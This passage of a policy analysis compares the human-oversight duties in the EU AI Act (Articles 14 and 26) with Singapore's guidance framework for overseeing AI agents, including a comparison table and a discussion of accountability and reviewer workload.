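The EU's AI Act has binding rules on human oversight, but like its logging duties, they cover only high-risk systems such as hiring software and don't apply yet. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must build these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, monitor them, interpret their output, override them and stop them safely. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority", as quoted in Blue Note Logic's *Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems*, and to support those people. The organisations must also monitor the system and suspend its use if it presents a risk, according to Steptoe's *Obligations for Deployers of High-risk AI systems* (2024).

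Singapore's framework is guidance and covers organisations that deploy agents for any purpose.

| | EU AI Act | Singapore's framework |
|---|---|---|
| Before launch | Build in oversight tools and appoint competent people | Limit the agents' tools, data and freedom to plan |
| While agents work | Monitor, override and stop the system | Monitor automatically and pause or stop agents when serious alerts appear |
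| Approval of particular acts | Two people must confirm a remote biometric identification, with some exceptions | A person approves high-stakes, irreversible or unusual acts |
| Over-reliance on AI | Overseers must be able to stay aware of it | Organisations train reviewers and audit their decisions |

The EU rules are legally standalone, because a company can break them before any harm occurs and even if no agent does anything wrong. But Article 14 focuses much of the human oversight on the system while it is running, which derivative accountability also encourages. Its wording suits a recruiter reading a ranked list better than someone responsible for 40 subagents, and it sets no limit on how many agents one person may oversee. The article also relies partly on overseers being aware that they tend to trust AI too much, but Wu and colleagues' survey gives little reason to think that awareness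 is enough.

Under Singapore's framework, organisations and the humans who oversee agents "remain accountable for the agents' actions", which sounds derivative. Its practical advice is closer to the standalone design, because IMDA accepts that continuous human oversight becomes impractical at scale and tells organisations to limit the risks first. The framework doesn't determine who pays for harm, and IMDA's separate discussion paper on liability reached no firm conclusion.

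An organisation could also use the principle to blame an employee for a bad approval, which would turn reviewers into moral crumple zones. IMDA's advice on training and on auditing approvals reduces that danger, but Article 26 gives reviewers firmer protection because it will legally require employers to give them authority and support. An employer that expected one recruiter to check 1,000 agent actions in an afternoon would struggle to show that it had met this requirement.
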